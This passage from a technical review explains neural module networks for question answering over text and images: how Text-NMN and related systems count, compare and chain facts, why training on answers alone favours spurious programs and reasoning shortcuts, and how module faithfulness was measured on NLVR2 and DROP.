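| 30 | 40 | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | yes |

N1 is smaller with probability 0.56 + 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.86. The output is a mixture of the two selections, 0.86 · P1 + 0.14 · P2, so most of the weight goes to the first phrase. The comparison has no trained parameters of its own, so if the answer is wrong, training can only change the phrases or which numbers they are linked to. `time-diff` works in the same way, but adds up the probabilities of the date pairs that give the same difference in years.

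### Counting from a map that adds up to one

Unlike the attention maps of the original image network, Text-NMN's paragraph attention always sums to one, so its total does not depend on how many things it marks. If a passage has five touchdowns and each takes up ten words, each of those words gets a weight of about 0.02. The number of touchdowns can be recovered only by counting the separate stretches of higher weights.

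The `count` module has to learn to recognise these stretches. It multiplies the map by 1, 2, 5 and 10, probably so that small weights are easier to detect, and passes the four versions through a GRU. The GRU's output gives each word a score between 0 and 1, and the sum of the scores is the estimated count, c_v. The module turns this estimate into probabilities for the whole numbers c from 0 to 9:

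p(c) ∝ exp(−(c − c_v)² / 2v²), with v = 0.5

The `count` module turns an estimated count into probabilities for whole numbers, so an estimate of 2.4 gives about 59% for two and 39% for three. Gupta and colleagues first trained the module on artificial attention maps with a known number of highlighted stretches. In one example, `find` marks the five rushing touchdowns in a football report and `count` correctly gives five. A count of zero is awkward, however, because `filter` rescales its map to add up to one even when nothing in the passage fits.

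### Results on the questions the modules cover

Gupta and colleagues tested Text-NMN on about a quarter of DROP. They used the first words of each question to select question types their modules could handle, which gave 20,000 questions for training and validation and 1,800 for testing.

The strongest competitor was MTMSN, by Hu, Peng and colleagues, which also uses BERT but composes no program. It predicts whether the answer is a phrase, a sum or difference, a count, or 100 minus some number, then uses a separate output layer for that type. To count, it predicts a number directly from a summary of the passage and the question, without marking what it counted.

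With BERT, Text-NMN scored 77.4 F1 and MTMSN scored 76.5. Text-NMN also led by 0.9 points in exactly correct answers, or about 16 test questions. With a GRU in place of BERT, Text-NMN scored 73.1, compared with 62.1 for NAQANet, the model that Dua and colleagues published with the dataset. The modules made a larger difference when the word vectors were weaker.

Text-NMN's advantage over MTMSN was larger with less training data, especially with 10 to 25% of the training questions. Text-NMN also had labels that MTMSN did not, so the advantage comes from the modules and the labels together. Gupta and colleagues say the modular structure makes these labels useful, since it is obvious where a module network can use a correct program or set of numbers. The comparison covers only questions chosen to suit the modules, and MTMSN scored higher on DROP as a whole.

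Two years later, *Improving Numerical Reasoning Skills in the Modular Approach for Complex Question Answering* (Guo, Li and Haffari, 2021) improved the system on the same questions. In the original system, `find-num` and `find-date` receive no question words. When asked whether the election of Russia's Constituent Assembly came before the abolition of ranks in the army, it linked the assembly to its dissolution in January 1918 instead of its election on 12 November, and answered wrongly. In the new version, half the weight in these modules comes from comparing the numbers directly with the question words. It also favours links between a phrase and a number in the same sentence.

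| F1 by question type | Share of test (%) | MTMSN | Text-NMN | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which event came first or last | 18.6 | 85.2 | 82.6 | 86.0 |
| Years between two events | 17.9 | 72.5 | 75.4 | 78.6 |
| Which group is larger or smaller | 19.3 | 85.1 | 92.7 | 90.1 |
| Find a number | 13.5 | 80.7 | 86.1 | 90.1 |
| Count | 17.6 | 61.6 | 55.7 | 61.8 |
| Find a person or thing | 12.8 | 66.6 | 69.7 | 73.2 |
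| All | | 76.5 | 77.4 | 80.4 |

Text-NMN lost most of its lead over MTMSN on counting questions. On the other five question types combined, it was about three points ahead. Gupta and colleagues report that the `count` module was unstable in training and beat MTMSN in only some of their runs. They suggest that a counting answer such as "five" gives weak feedback because it does not indicate which five things to mark.

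Counting is also difficult for a network without modules. *Teaching Neural Module Networks to Do Arithmetic* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2022) compared three systems on a somewhat wider set of questions, and all three did worst on counting out of six question types. One of the three, NumNet, was designed for numerical questions and has no modules, and it scored 52.4 on counting.

Some errors came from the parser's choice of program. For "How many touchdown passes did Tom Brady throw in the season?", the parser wrote `count(find)`, although the system only had to look up the total stated in the passage. For a question about whether the failed attempt to assassinate Lenin or the Red Terror happened last, the system compared dates, but the order had to be inferred from the text. Because the right program depends on what the passage contains, Gupta and colleagues conclude that the parser should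 take the passage into account.

General language models have since exceeded these scores without modules. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), three such models scored between 88.2 and 88.7 F1 on DROP when given one example.

### Following a chain between two articles

Arithmetic matters less in HotpotQA than finding the right intermediate fact. One question asks what government post the actress who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell* held. A reader first has to find out that she was Shirley Temple, whose name is not in the question, and then look up her post. Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Self-Assembling Modular Networks for Interpretable Multi-Hop Reasoning*, built a network with four modules for questions of this kind:

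- `Find` compares the question with the text and marks the words that fit the current part of the question.
- `Relocate` starts from words that an earlier module marked. It averages their vectors into one vector b, multiplies every word vector in the text by b, and runs `Find` on the result. If the first step marked "Shirley Temple", b represents her and steers the second search.
- `Compare` averages the words marked by two earlier modules into vectors h₁ and h₂. It passes both, their difference and the current part of the question through two layers, whose output helps to decide between yes and no.
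- `NoOp` does nothing, so short questions can use fewer steps.

The question about the actress needs `Relocate(Find())`. A question about whether two men have the same nationality needs `Compare(Find(), Find())`.

Jiang and Bansal's controller comes from Stack-NMN, the image system of Hu and colleagues. At each step, it mixes the modules and gives them a weighted mixture of the question's words as a sub-question. Stack-NMN keeps one weight per image position on its stack, while Jiang and Bansal's network keeps a whole vector per word and reduces it to a weight only when a module needs one.

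Jiang and Bansal made two additions that helped training. HotpotQA does not label the intermediate answer, so they used the title of one supporting article as the label if it also appeared in the other, and trained the first `Find` to mark it. They also trained the modules and controller in turn, on different questions. When the modules and controller trained together, the controller settled on fixed layouts in fewer than 20 steps.

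Each question comes with ten articles, two of which contain the evidence. The table gives results on 3,703 test questions. The reader without modules is a standard attention network that processes the question and text in one pass.

| | Exact answers (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reader without modules | 42.7 | 55.8 |
| Stack-NMN with its image modules | 30.9 | 39.9 |
| Jiang and Bansal's network | 49.6 | 62.7 |
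| The same, without the intermediate label | 45.9 | 57.2 |
| The same, without `Relocate` | 46.8 | 59.2 |
| The same, without `Compare` | 48.9 | 62.5 |

The image modules did badly on text, so the new designs were necessary. The full network scored 6.9 F1 points higher than the plain reader, but about 5.5 of those points depend on the intermediate label, which the plain reader did not have. Removing `Compare` made almost no difference overall and lowered the score on comparison questions in the validation set by only 1.2 points.

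Jiang and Bansal also added misleading articles to the validation questions, so that shortcuts would lead to wrong answers. The share of exact answers fell from 43.1% to 34.0% for the plain reader and from 50.1% to 44.7% for the module network. The module network relied less on shortcuts but did not avoid them.

Jiang and Bansal checked the layouts against those an expert would choose. The most heavily weighted modules matched the expert's choice for up to 99.9% of bridge questions, such as the one about the actress, and for 68.6% of yes-or-no comparisons. The first figure is less impressive than it looks because every bridge question had the same expected layout, `Find` then `Relocate`. They also ran this check on the validation questions, which they had used to train the controller.

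With BERT, the module network lost its advantage in accuracy, scoring 71.3 F1 against 70.7 for BERT alone and 56.6% exact answers against 56.7%. But its layouts improved, matching the expert's for 96.9% of yes-or-no comparisons.

HotpotQA scores are weak evidence that a system reasons in steps. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) reached 67 F1 with a BERT reader built to take only one step. People who did not see all the necessary paragraphs could still answer over 80% of the questions. Often the question asks for a particular kind of thing, and only one candidate in the text fits.

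Researchers still use the dataset, now to test agents built on language models. The agent in *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) records each sub-question in plain language, along with the finding, the supporting article and the entity that links this step to the next. A separate call to a language model then checks whether the article supports the finding.

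## Why does training on answers alone go wrong?

Both Text-NMN and the network by Jiang and Bansal needed more than correct answers to train well, because of how training on answers alone divides corrections among programs and modules.

### What the objective rewards

Text-NMN maximises the marginal likelihood of the answer, J = Σ_z p(y | z) · p(z | q), which is the probability of giving the correct answer y to the question q when a program z is sampled from the parser's distribution. J sums over programs because the training data do not show which one is right. The full sum has far too many terms to compute, so Gupta and colleagues approximate it with beam search, which builds programs one module at a time and keeps only the four most probable at each step. If the correct program drops out of the four, it gets no update.

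Training usually maximises log J, and the gradient shows where the corrections go:

∇ log J = Σ_z π_z · [ ∇ log p(y | z) + ∇ log p(z | q) ]

π_z = p(y | z) · p(z | q) / J

The weight π_z is program z's share of J, which is also the posterior probability of z given the answer. The first term in the brackets adjusts the modules and the second adjusts the parser, and π_z scales both. J depends only on the answer, so it can be high even if the program doesn't match the question or `find` marks the wrong words.

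### Programs that are right by accident

A spurious program is a wrong program that happens to produce the right answer. *Neural Symbolic Machines* (2016) gives an example in which a system is asked where someone died and looks up their place of birth, which is the same place. The program gets full credit in training but would give the wrong answer for most other people.

Programs that produce the right result without matching the instruction can vastly outnumber correct ones. In *From Language to Programs*, Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017) trained a parser on instructions for moving people around a scene, with only the scenes before and after each instruction as supervision. One instruction sends a man with a yellow hat to the spot just left of a woman dressed in blue. The correct program is `move(hasHat(yellow), leftOf(hasShirt(blue)))`, but `move(hasShirt(red), 1)`, which moves the person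 in a red shirt to position 1, produces the same final scene. Guu and colleagues found an average of at least 1,600 programs per training example that produced the right scene, and almost none of them matched the instruction.

An untrained parser also tends to give a short program a higher probability than a long one. If it chooses evenly among ten options at each step, a given three-step program has a probability of one in 1,000 and a given five-step program one in 100,000. The search therefore tends to find short spurious programs first, and the weights π_z then favour programs that are already probable. If a spurious program is 100 times as probable as the correct one and both give the right answer, the spurious program receives about 99% of the update.

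On one training example, ordinary beam-search training assigned a probability of 0.887 to a single spurious program, which moved "person 2" to position 2. At test time, the same system referred to people only by position and never by their hats or shirts.

### A worked example

Suppose a passage reports three field goals. Brandt kicked two, including the longest, and Mills kicked the other. The question is "Who kicked the longest field goal?"

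The right program is `span(relocate(find-max-num(find)))`. A spurious program, `span(relocate(find))`, skips the comparison of lengths and answers with the kicker of any field goal. Because Brandt kicked two of the three, the spurious program might give "Brandt" a probability of 0.6. The right program might give "Brandt" only 0.2, because its `find-max-num` module has not yet learned which number belongs to which kick. These numbers are illustrative, as is the assumption that the parser initially gives each program a probability of 0.5.

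Now hold the modules fixed and repeatedly replace each program's probability with its posterior share. The first update for the spurious program is:

(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.75

| | Right program | Spurious program | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| After one update | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| After two updates | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| After three updates | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.59 |

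Each update triples the odds of the spurious program, because 0.6 is three times 0.2. Real training moves in the same direction in smaller steps. If the parser uses a softmax over the two programs, the gradient on a program's score is π_z − p(z | q), which starts at +0.25 for the spurious program. J rises throughout, so the training curve looks good even though the parser is getting worse.

Other training questions can correct this. Guu and colleagues point out that if many instructions mention a yellow hat, the correct programs all contain `hasHat(yellow)`, while the spurious ones follow no consistent pattern and may cancel out. In the field goal example, though, this would not help much at first. Suppose that in another passage a player made only one of the three kicks, but it was the longest. The spurious program still gives that player about 0.33, more than the right program's 0.2, so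 training can't favour the right program until its modules work.

### How the parser and the modules reinforce each other's errors

In real training the modules change too, in proportion to the same weights. In the example, the right program's modules get a quarter of the correction after the first update and a tenth after the second, so `find-max-num` hardly improves. Most of the correction trains the modules for the spurious program, in which `relocate` has to produce "Brandt" without any comparison of lengths. BERT's word vectors contain a lot of context, so `relocate` may learn to favour the kicker of the longest field goal by itself. The spurious program's likelihood then rises above 0.6, and the parser moves further towards that program.

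Gupta and colleagues describe this loop as a reason that joint training fails. A wrong program trains its modules for the wrong job, and their outputs then train the parser wrongly. The starting point matters a lot. On SQOOP, Bahdanau and colleagues used the same kind of sum over two layouts, and training often did not settle on the right layout if that layout started with a low probability.

The loop can also favor the right program. If training had already brought that program's likelihood to 0.9 in the field goal example, the same three updates would raise the program's probability from 0.5 to 0.60, then 0.69, then 0.77.

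### Correct programs with wrong module outputs

Giving the parser the right program for every question removes both the spurious programs and the loop, but it does not ensure that each module learns its intended function. For "How many yards was the shortest goal?", the answer gives feedback only on the shortest goal, although `find-num` should also return the lengths of the others.

Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models*, found this problem in a version of Text-NMN trained with a program label for every question. In questions about the longest field goal, `find` should mark all the field goals and `find-max-num` should then choose among them, but `find` marked only the longest, leaving `find-max-num` with one candidate. The answers were still right, so training did not correct `find`. But "How many field goals were scored?"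 uses the same module, and marking only one field goal there gives a wrong answer.

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, call such cases reasoning shortcuts. They study systems in which a neural network recognises concepts in the input and fixed, correct rules turn the concepts into an answer, which is close to a module network that always has the right program. In their simplest example, the network sees pictures of two handwritten digits and learns only from their sum. The training data are a 4 and a 5 with the answer 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the answer 5. A network that reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 gets both sums right. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 readings fit the data, and only one is correct.

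More varied data can solve this problem. If the network reads each digit separately, adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only the correct reading. In some other tasks, no amount of data is enough. If the answer indicates only whether two binary digits differ, a network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 always gives the right answer.

Even when the answers determine the concepts, a low answer error guarantees less accuracy on each concept as the number of concepts grows. Marconato and colleagues describe a 2023 theorem for a network that reads k inputs separately. It applies when the rules meet a certain condition, as digit sums do, and it bounds the error on single inputs by roughly the k-th root of the error on answers. Ignoring constants, an answer error of 1% allows an error of up to 10% on each input for k = 2 and about 40% for k = 5. Real errors may be well below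 the bound.

### Errors that compound at run time

Even if every module has learned its proper job, errors can also compound across steps when the trained system runs. Suppose a program has five steps, each is right 90% of the time, their errors are independent, and the answer is right only if all five steps are. The answer is then right 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time. In general, N such steps with an error rate of ε all succeed with probability (1 − ε)^N, as *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sets out. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that with 99% accuracy per step, the chance of a fully correct run falls below one half at 69 steps.

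It is a strong assumption that the steps in a module network succeed independently, because the modules read the same word vectors and each works on the output of another. Without that assumption, the probability that all steps are right is the product of each step's probability of being right given that the earlier steps were right. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) uses this product for questions that need several facts.

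Suppose each question takes five steps. Half the passages are easy, and every step is right. The other half are hard, and each step is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. Each step is then right 90% of the time on average, but all five are right for only about 66% of questions. With the same 90% average, that figure would be 90% if the steps always failed on the same questions, and 50% if no two ever failed on the same question.

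The answer can also be right when a step fails. If failed runs on a yes-or-no question give the right answer half the time, accuracy rises from 59% to about 80%. Answer accuracy therefore overstates how often the steps work.

Soft distributions help when an early module splits its weight between phrases and a later one can identify the right phrase. Suppose `find` puts 0.55 on the wrong kick and 0.45 on the right one. A system that kept only the top choice would lose the right kick. If `filter` then scores the two kicks 0.1 and 0.95 for "in the second quarter", the right kick ends up with about 89% of the weight. Soft distributions help much less when a module puts nearly all its weight on the wrong phrase, because a later module then has almost no weight on the right one to work with.

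Forcing a network to stay uncertain during training does not rule out shortcuts either. Marconato and colleagues explain that this prevents the network from settling on one wrong reading but not from mixing several. For example, a network given a 4 and a 5 could put half its probability on 3 + 6 and half on 2 + 7 and still answer 9 with certainty.

### Better signals for choosing programs

Some remedies change only the search and the weights. Guu and colleagues added randomness to beam search, so that it sometimes keeps partial programs to which the parser assigns low probability. They also evened out the weights by raising each π_z to a power β and rescaling them to add up to one. Setting β = 1 leaves the weights unchanged, and β = 0 gives equal weight to all programs that produce the right answer.

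Together the two changes raised accuracy on the instructions about people in hats and shirts from 32.5% to 46.2%, and by about five points on two other tasks. No single value of β suited every task. Equal weights alone raised accuracy on the first task from 33.5% to 42.4%, but lowered it on one of the others from 34.3% to 23.5%. This method needs no labels, but it would not carry over directly to module networks, because almost every program there gives the right answer some probability, and equal weights would also reward nonsensical programs.

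Testing a program on several inputs is another way to expose a spurious one. *Weakly-supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples* (2017) uses a dataset that pairs each true-or-false sentence with four images. If a spurious program is right half the time, it has a 1 in 16 chance of being right on all four. This check alone was not enough for training to succeed, and the system also needed abstract examples, in which general categories replace specific words.

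Gupta, Singh and Gardner (2021), in *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing*, used the same kind of data but gave the parser an extra reward when sentences that share a phrase had programs that share the matching part. For example, the programs for "There is a yellow object above a black object" and "There are 2 boxes with a yellow object above a black object" should share a part. The share of sentences with right answers on all four images rose from 61.3% to 71.0% on the public test set. Most of this gain came from rewriting the programming language so that a phrase could always have the same translation, which raised the share to 69.6%. Both the rewriting and the choice of the 11 sets of phrases used to match sentences were done by hand.

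For Text-NMN, Gupta and colleagues wrote patterns that give the correct program for 2,000 of the 20,000 training questions. Any question of the form "what happened first, A or B?", for example, gets `span(compare-date-lt(find, find))`, with the two `find` modules attending to A and B. For these questions, training maximises the probability of the known program and of the answer given that program, rather than summing over programs, so spurious programs don't contribute to the objective.

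To write the patterns, a person had to read the questions and notice how they repeat, as football questions in particular do. Gupta and colleagues did not report a run without these program labels, so the labels' separate effect is unknown. Text Modular Networks, which split a question into plain-language sub-questions, use automatically extracted hints for a similar purpose.

### Better signals for the modules

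In early runs, Text-NMN's `find-num`, `find-date` and `relocate` modules often linked a phrase to a number, date or name far away in the passage. Gupta and colleagues added an objective that favours nearby links. For `find-num`, it is:

H = −Σ_i log( Σ_j 1[ n_j within 10 words of i ] · A_ij )

A_ij is the weight with which passage word i points to number j, and n_j is that number's position. If 30% of a word's weight falls on numbers within ten words of it, the word adds 1.20 to the loss; at 90%, it adds 0.11. The loss does not indicate which nearby number is right.

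Gupta and colleagues also generated labels for module outputs on 1,000 questions, about half of those with program labels. For "how many yards was the longest touchdown?", a rule finds every mention of "touchdown" and assumes that the closest number is its length. The table shows F1 scores with and without the two aids.

| | Text-NMN with BERT | Text-NMN with GRU |
|---|---|---|
| Both aids | 77.4 | 73.1 |
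| Nearby-link objective only | 76.3 | 71.8 |
| Module-output labels only | training diverges | 57.3 |

The nearby-link objective added almost 16 points to the smaller system's score, and the BERT version could not train without it. The module-output labels added only about one point. Gupta and colleagues call the objective unsupervised because it needs no labels, but it relies on a human observation that reports usually put a kick and its length close together. It cannot help when two dates are equally close to an event, and it favors the wrong link when a passage gives the number much later.

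Text-NMN also uses both kinds of label in a curriculum, which orders training from easier to harder material. For the first five passes through the data, it trains only on labelled questions that do not involve counting, so the modules can start to specialise before the parser has to choose among programs on its own. The designer decides which questions count as easy. Gupta and colleagues did not measure the effect of the curriculum separately either.

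The training method from 2021 that uses paired examples deals directly with the `find` module that marked only the longest field goal. If two questions about the same passage share part of their programs, the shared part should give the same output. Training therefore adds a penalty for any difference between the two outputs, g₁ and g₂:

KL(g₁ ‖ g₂) + KL(g₂ ‖ g₁)

KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and the penalty is zero only if the two are identical. The method needs neither the correct output nor an answer to the second question, so pairs are easy to build from templates. For example, "Who kicked the longest field goal?" is paired with a new question, "What were the field goals?", because both use `find` on "field goal". Gupta and colleagues also found pairs already in the data and used a language model to write more questions.

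With all three sources of pairs, the test score rose from 70.3 to 73.5 F1, just above the 72.8 of MTMSN, the BERT system without modules. Module outputs also came closer to the correct words, with a measure of their deviation falling from 46.3 to 13.0. The system improved on programs whose structure it had not seen in training. On questions that require filtering events and then picking the largest or smallest, the score rose from 55.6 to 62.3. When the system received the correct program at test time, the score on these questions rose from 59.7 to 71.5.

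A smaller experiment shows which pairs matter. It covers only questions about the longest event, the shortest event or the number of events. The table gives F1 scores.

| Question types with constructed pairs | Longest and shortest | Counting | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1 | 36.2 | 57.4 |
| Longest, shortest | 85.5 | 39.7 | 60.9 |
| Longest, counting | 81.4 | 43.0 | 60.8 |
| Longest, shortest, counting | 85.4 | 58.8 | 71.1 |

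If the pairs cover only longest and counting questions, `find` can satisfy the penalty by also marking the longest field goal for the new question. Adding questions about the shortest makes this much harder, because the same output has to work for both the longest and the shortest. Counting improved far more with all three types than with any two.

These gains depend on a lot of supervision. All 18,299 training questions had program labels, some from rules and some from paid annotators, and people wrote the templates. The method therefore corrects module outputs only after other information has determined the programs.

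More recent work looks for ways to make each part learn its intended meaning with less labelling. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) gives the network a few labelled examples of each concept and makes it classify new inputs by their similarity to these examples. It reports large improvements in concept learning, including on driving scenes. According to Marconato and colleagues, such examples can exclude as many shortcuts as labelling every concept if the concepts form separate clusters in the network's internal representation. But on the driving scenes, neither method prevents all shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues conclude that how to prevent shortcuts effectively without much annotation is still an open problem.

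### Answer rewards for language models

Language models trained on checkable answers have a similar problem, although they reason in text rather than through modules. In an example from *ContextRL* (2026), a model looks at a picture of two pairs of magnets and chooses the right option after wrongly concluding that two facing south poles attract. A reward based only on the answer would reinforce this mistake.

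*FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models reach correct answers in mathematics through flawed reasoning. A stronger model checked the reasoning behind correct answers from three language models and found flaws in 20 to 40% of them. When one model was trained further with answer-only rewards, its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its correct answers with flawed reasoning stayed at about 30%.

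Ding and colleagues then lowered the reward for a right answer with flawed reasoning to 0, compared with 1 for a fully correct solution and −1 for a wrong answer. Flawed solutions still earn more than wrong answers, which helps early in training, when the model produces few correct solutions. As correct solutions become common, the reward for flawed ones falls below the average, and training starts to discourage them. The change reduced the share of flawed solutions and improved scores on competition mathematics and science questions.

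The method replaces labels for each step with a second model that judges the reasoning, so its results depend on that judge. Ding and colleagues found that many existing models flagged trivial faults, such as an unsimplified fraction, as errors. They therefore trained their own smaller judge on error locations marked by another language model.

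## Do the modules do what their names say?

The steps of a module network look like an explanation of its answer, since anyone can inspect which regions `find[dogs]` marked. But until 2018, papers offered little more than example pictures as evidence that people could understand these networks. Hu and colleagues noted that no earlier paper included a human study, and they ran one comparing Stack-NMN with MAC, the multi-step attention network without modules.

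In one experiment, people saw the image regions and question words that the network weighted most heavily at each step, together with its final answer. They rated how clearly they could follow the reasoning, from 1 (unclear) to 4 (clear). In another, they saw the steps without the answer and judged whether the network had got the question right. The network had answered half of the examples correctly, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The table shows the results, with 95% confidence intervals for the second experiment.

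| | Clarity of the steps | Correct predictions (%) | CLEVR accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack-NMN, trained with expert layouts | 3.47 | 54.5 ± 6.9 | 96.5 |
| Stack-NMN, trained without them | 3.33 | 62.5 ± 6.7 | 93.0 |
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5 ± 6.9 | 98.9 |

People found the modular steps much easier to follow than MAC's, although MAC's rating may have been lower because it ran 12 steps per question, more than Stack-NMN used on average. The steps helped people much less with predicting errors. Their predictions were clearly better than guessing only for the Stack-NMN trained without expert layouts, and its interval overlaps MAC's. The version with the clearest steps did not measurably help them. Hu and colleagues suspect that a network trained on expert layouts can copy an intuitive layout without solving the problem that way.

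A clarity rating shows whether the steps look sensible to a person. To check whether they are correct, someone has to decide what each module should have marked and compare that with what it marked.

### Measuring the output of each module

*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) made this comparison and introduced the term "module-wise faithfulness" for the degree to which each module's output matches what its name describes. Annotators supplied the correct module outputs for 536 examples from NLVR2, the dataset of sentences about pairs of photographs, and 215 questions from DROP. The networks received the correct program for each example, so parser errors could not affect the scores.

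Their image network builds on LXMERT, a transformer that reads the sentence and the images together. An object detector proposes 36 boxes per image, and each module gives every box a probability of belonging to its output. The annotators drew their own boxes. A drawn box and a proposed box match if the area they share is more than half of the area they cover together. The faithfulness score combines two fractions:

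- Precision is the share of the boxes with a probability above 0.5 that match a drawn box.
- Recall is the share of the drawn boxes that match a box with a probability above 0.5.

F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R). Suppose a photograph shows five dogs and `find[dogs]` gives five boxes a probability above 0.5. Four boxes are on dogs, two of them on the same dog, and the fifth is on a bush. Precision is 4/5, recall is 3/5 because the module found three of the five dogs, and F1 is 0.69. Subramanian and colleagues average F1 over all examples. Even a perfect network would score only 0.89, because the detector sometimes proposes no box that fits the drawn one.

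For the text network, an extended version of Text-NMN, the annotators marked the spans of words that each module should select, and the error score is:

I = −Σ_i log( Σ_{j in span i} p_j )

Here p_j is the weight the module puts on word j, and a lower score is better. If a passage has three field goals and `find` puts a third of its weight on each, the score is 3 × ln 3 ≈ 3.3. If it puts 0.98 on the longest and 0.01 on each of the others, the score is about 9.2. Because the weights add up to one, even a perfect output scores above zero when there are several spans. The score can therefore be used to rank systems on the same questions, but it does not show how far each is from perfect.

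### How a counting module takes over

Take the program `count(filter[black](find[dogs]))` and suppose that the right count is four. Training can correct `find` and `filter` only through `count`. The design of `count` affects every NLVR2 program, because the network also handles "there is a dog" by checking whether the count is at least one. Subramanian and colleagues compared three designs:

- Layer-count multiplies each box's image features by its probability, adds up the results and passes the sum through trained layers that output a number.
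- Sum-count adds up the probabilities and has nothing to learn.
- Graph-count learns to merge overlapping boxes and discount improbable ones. It has fewer than 300 parameters and receives no image features.

Layer-count can do the work of the modules below it. LXMERT has already combined the sentence with the image features, so the trained layers may be able to recover the number of black dogs from those features even if `find` and `filter` mark the wrong boxes. In one published example, `find` gave meaningless probabilities to most boxes, but `count` still returned the correct number, three.

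Sum-count adds up the probabilities of the boxes, so if they total two and the right count is four, training can reduce the error only by changing the probabilities. But it counts a dog twice if two boxes cover it, and it counts 20 boxes with a probability of 5% each as one dog. Graph-count is a compromise between Sum-count and a module that can reduce the error without changing the probabilities.

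The table gives the results on NLVR2. Its last three systems add fixes to the word vectors and to the training of `find` and `filter`.

| System | Accuracy (%) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT without modules | 71.7 | | | |
| Layer-count | 71.2 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Sum-count | 68.4 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Graph-count | 69.6 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Graph-count, isolated words | 67.3 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
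| Graph-count, pretrained modules | 69.6 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Graph-count, both remedies | 68.7 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Best possible score | | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.89 |

With Layer-count, the module network was almost as accurate as LXMERT, but its modules rarely did what their names say. Its F1 is far below its precision and recall because each figure is an average over examples, and examples with high precision mostly did not have high recall. When all examples are pooled, only 7% of the boxes its modules marked were correct, compared with 25% for Sum-count. Replacing Layer-count with either simpler design raised F1 from 0.11 to 0.28 without any new labels, though Graph-count lowered accuracy by 1.6 points.

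*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) reports a similar effect in a much simpler network, designed to study how modules specialise. Each of two modules received one handwritten digit and had to recognise it. The task also depended on whether the two digits were both odd or both even, so each module needed only one bit of information about the other's digit. The modules still specialised only weakly when they had about 11% of the possible connections between them, and specialisation rose sharply only when there were very few connections.

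Smaller modules and a narrow layer just before the output also increased specialisation. Béna and Goodman suggest that the narrow layer may prevent the output layer from doing the modules' tasks. Layer-count's trained layers seem to do other modules' tasks in this way on NLVR2. But the modules did not specialise when the two digits were often the same, because one digit then revealed a lot about the other.

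*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) also reports that dividing a network into separate groups of neurons does not give the groups meaningful roles. Sending each input to only a few groups, and different inputs to different groups, made the groups' activity depend on the input's class, with almost no loss of accuracy. This specialization still falls short of giving each module a job chosen in advance.

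### When "car" already contains "red"

Even with a simple `count`, `find` can do the filtering meant for `filter`. For the phrase "red car", the program is `filter[red](find[car])`, and `find` should receive only the word "car". But LXMERT computes the vector for "car" from the whole sentence, so the vector can also contain information about "red". `find` can then learn to mark only the red cars, which makes `filter` redundant without changing the answer.

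In one example, `find[llamas]` marked none of the llamas in the picture. The sentence contained the word "eating" and none of the llamas were eating, so Subramanian and colleagues think the module was in effect searching for llamas that were eating.

Their remedy is to blank out every word the module is not supposed to use and have LXMERT compute the vectors from the remaining words. The network then found the llamas. With Graph-count, recall rose from 0.39 to 0.51, but precision fell from 0.37 to 0.29 and accuracy fell by 2.3 points. Part of the loss may come from removing context that a module legitimately needs to recognise an object.

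They also pretrained `find` and `filter` on GQA, a dataset that pairs questions about photographs with correct programs. They chose questions that need only these two modules, such as "Are there any red cars?", and used existing object labels to mark each proposed box as right if it overlapped a labelled object by more than 75% and wrong if the overlap was below 25%. This is module-output supervision, but nobody had to label module outputs for the NLVR2 training examples. Pretraining raised F1 from 0.28 to 0.36 with no loss of accuracy.

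The two remedies together gave an F1 of 0.47 and an accuracy of 68.7%, which is 2.5 points below Layer-count's accuracy. The F1 is a large improvement but only about half of the best possible score. `find` reached 0.52 and `filter` 0.41, while `relocate`, which moves from an object to a related one, scored 0.21, below its 0.27 with Layer-count. `relocate` often has to mark something small, such as a dog's tongue. Its correct boxes cover 7% of the image on average, compared with 19% for `find`.

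Results also varied by object. `find[dogs]` averaged 0.71, rolls of toilet paper 0.22 and safety pins 0.05, so the modules work best on objects that are common in the data. The measure partly explains some low scores, since it is hard to draw a box around grass or water.

The size of the improvement depends on how the scores are averaged, as Subramanian and colleagues show with three alternatives. The table gives F1.

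| Scoring method | Layer-count | Graph-count, both remedies | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over examples | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| All examples pooled | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| Average over each use of a module | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Average over examples, near misses not penalised | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.89 |

The network with both remedies has the highest overall score under every method. Its score is more than four times Layer-count's under the main method, but only 1.4 times Layer-count's when each use of a module counts separately.

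### Faithfulness on paragraphs

On DROP, the parser had to learn its programs, and rules supplied the correct program for 4,000 training questions. Subramanian and colleagues scored the answers on the whole development set, not only on question types that suit the modules. They then tested the effects of adding labels for module outputs and of removing the modules that sort and compare.

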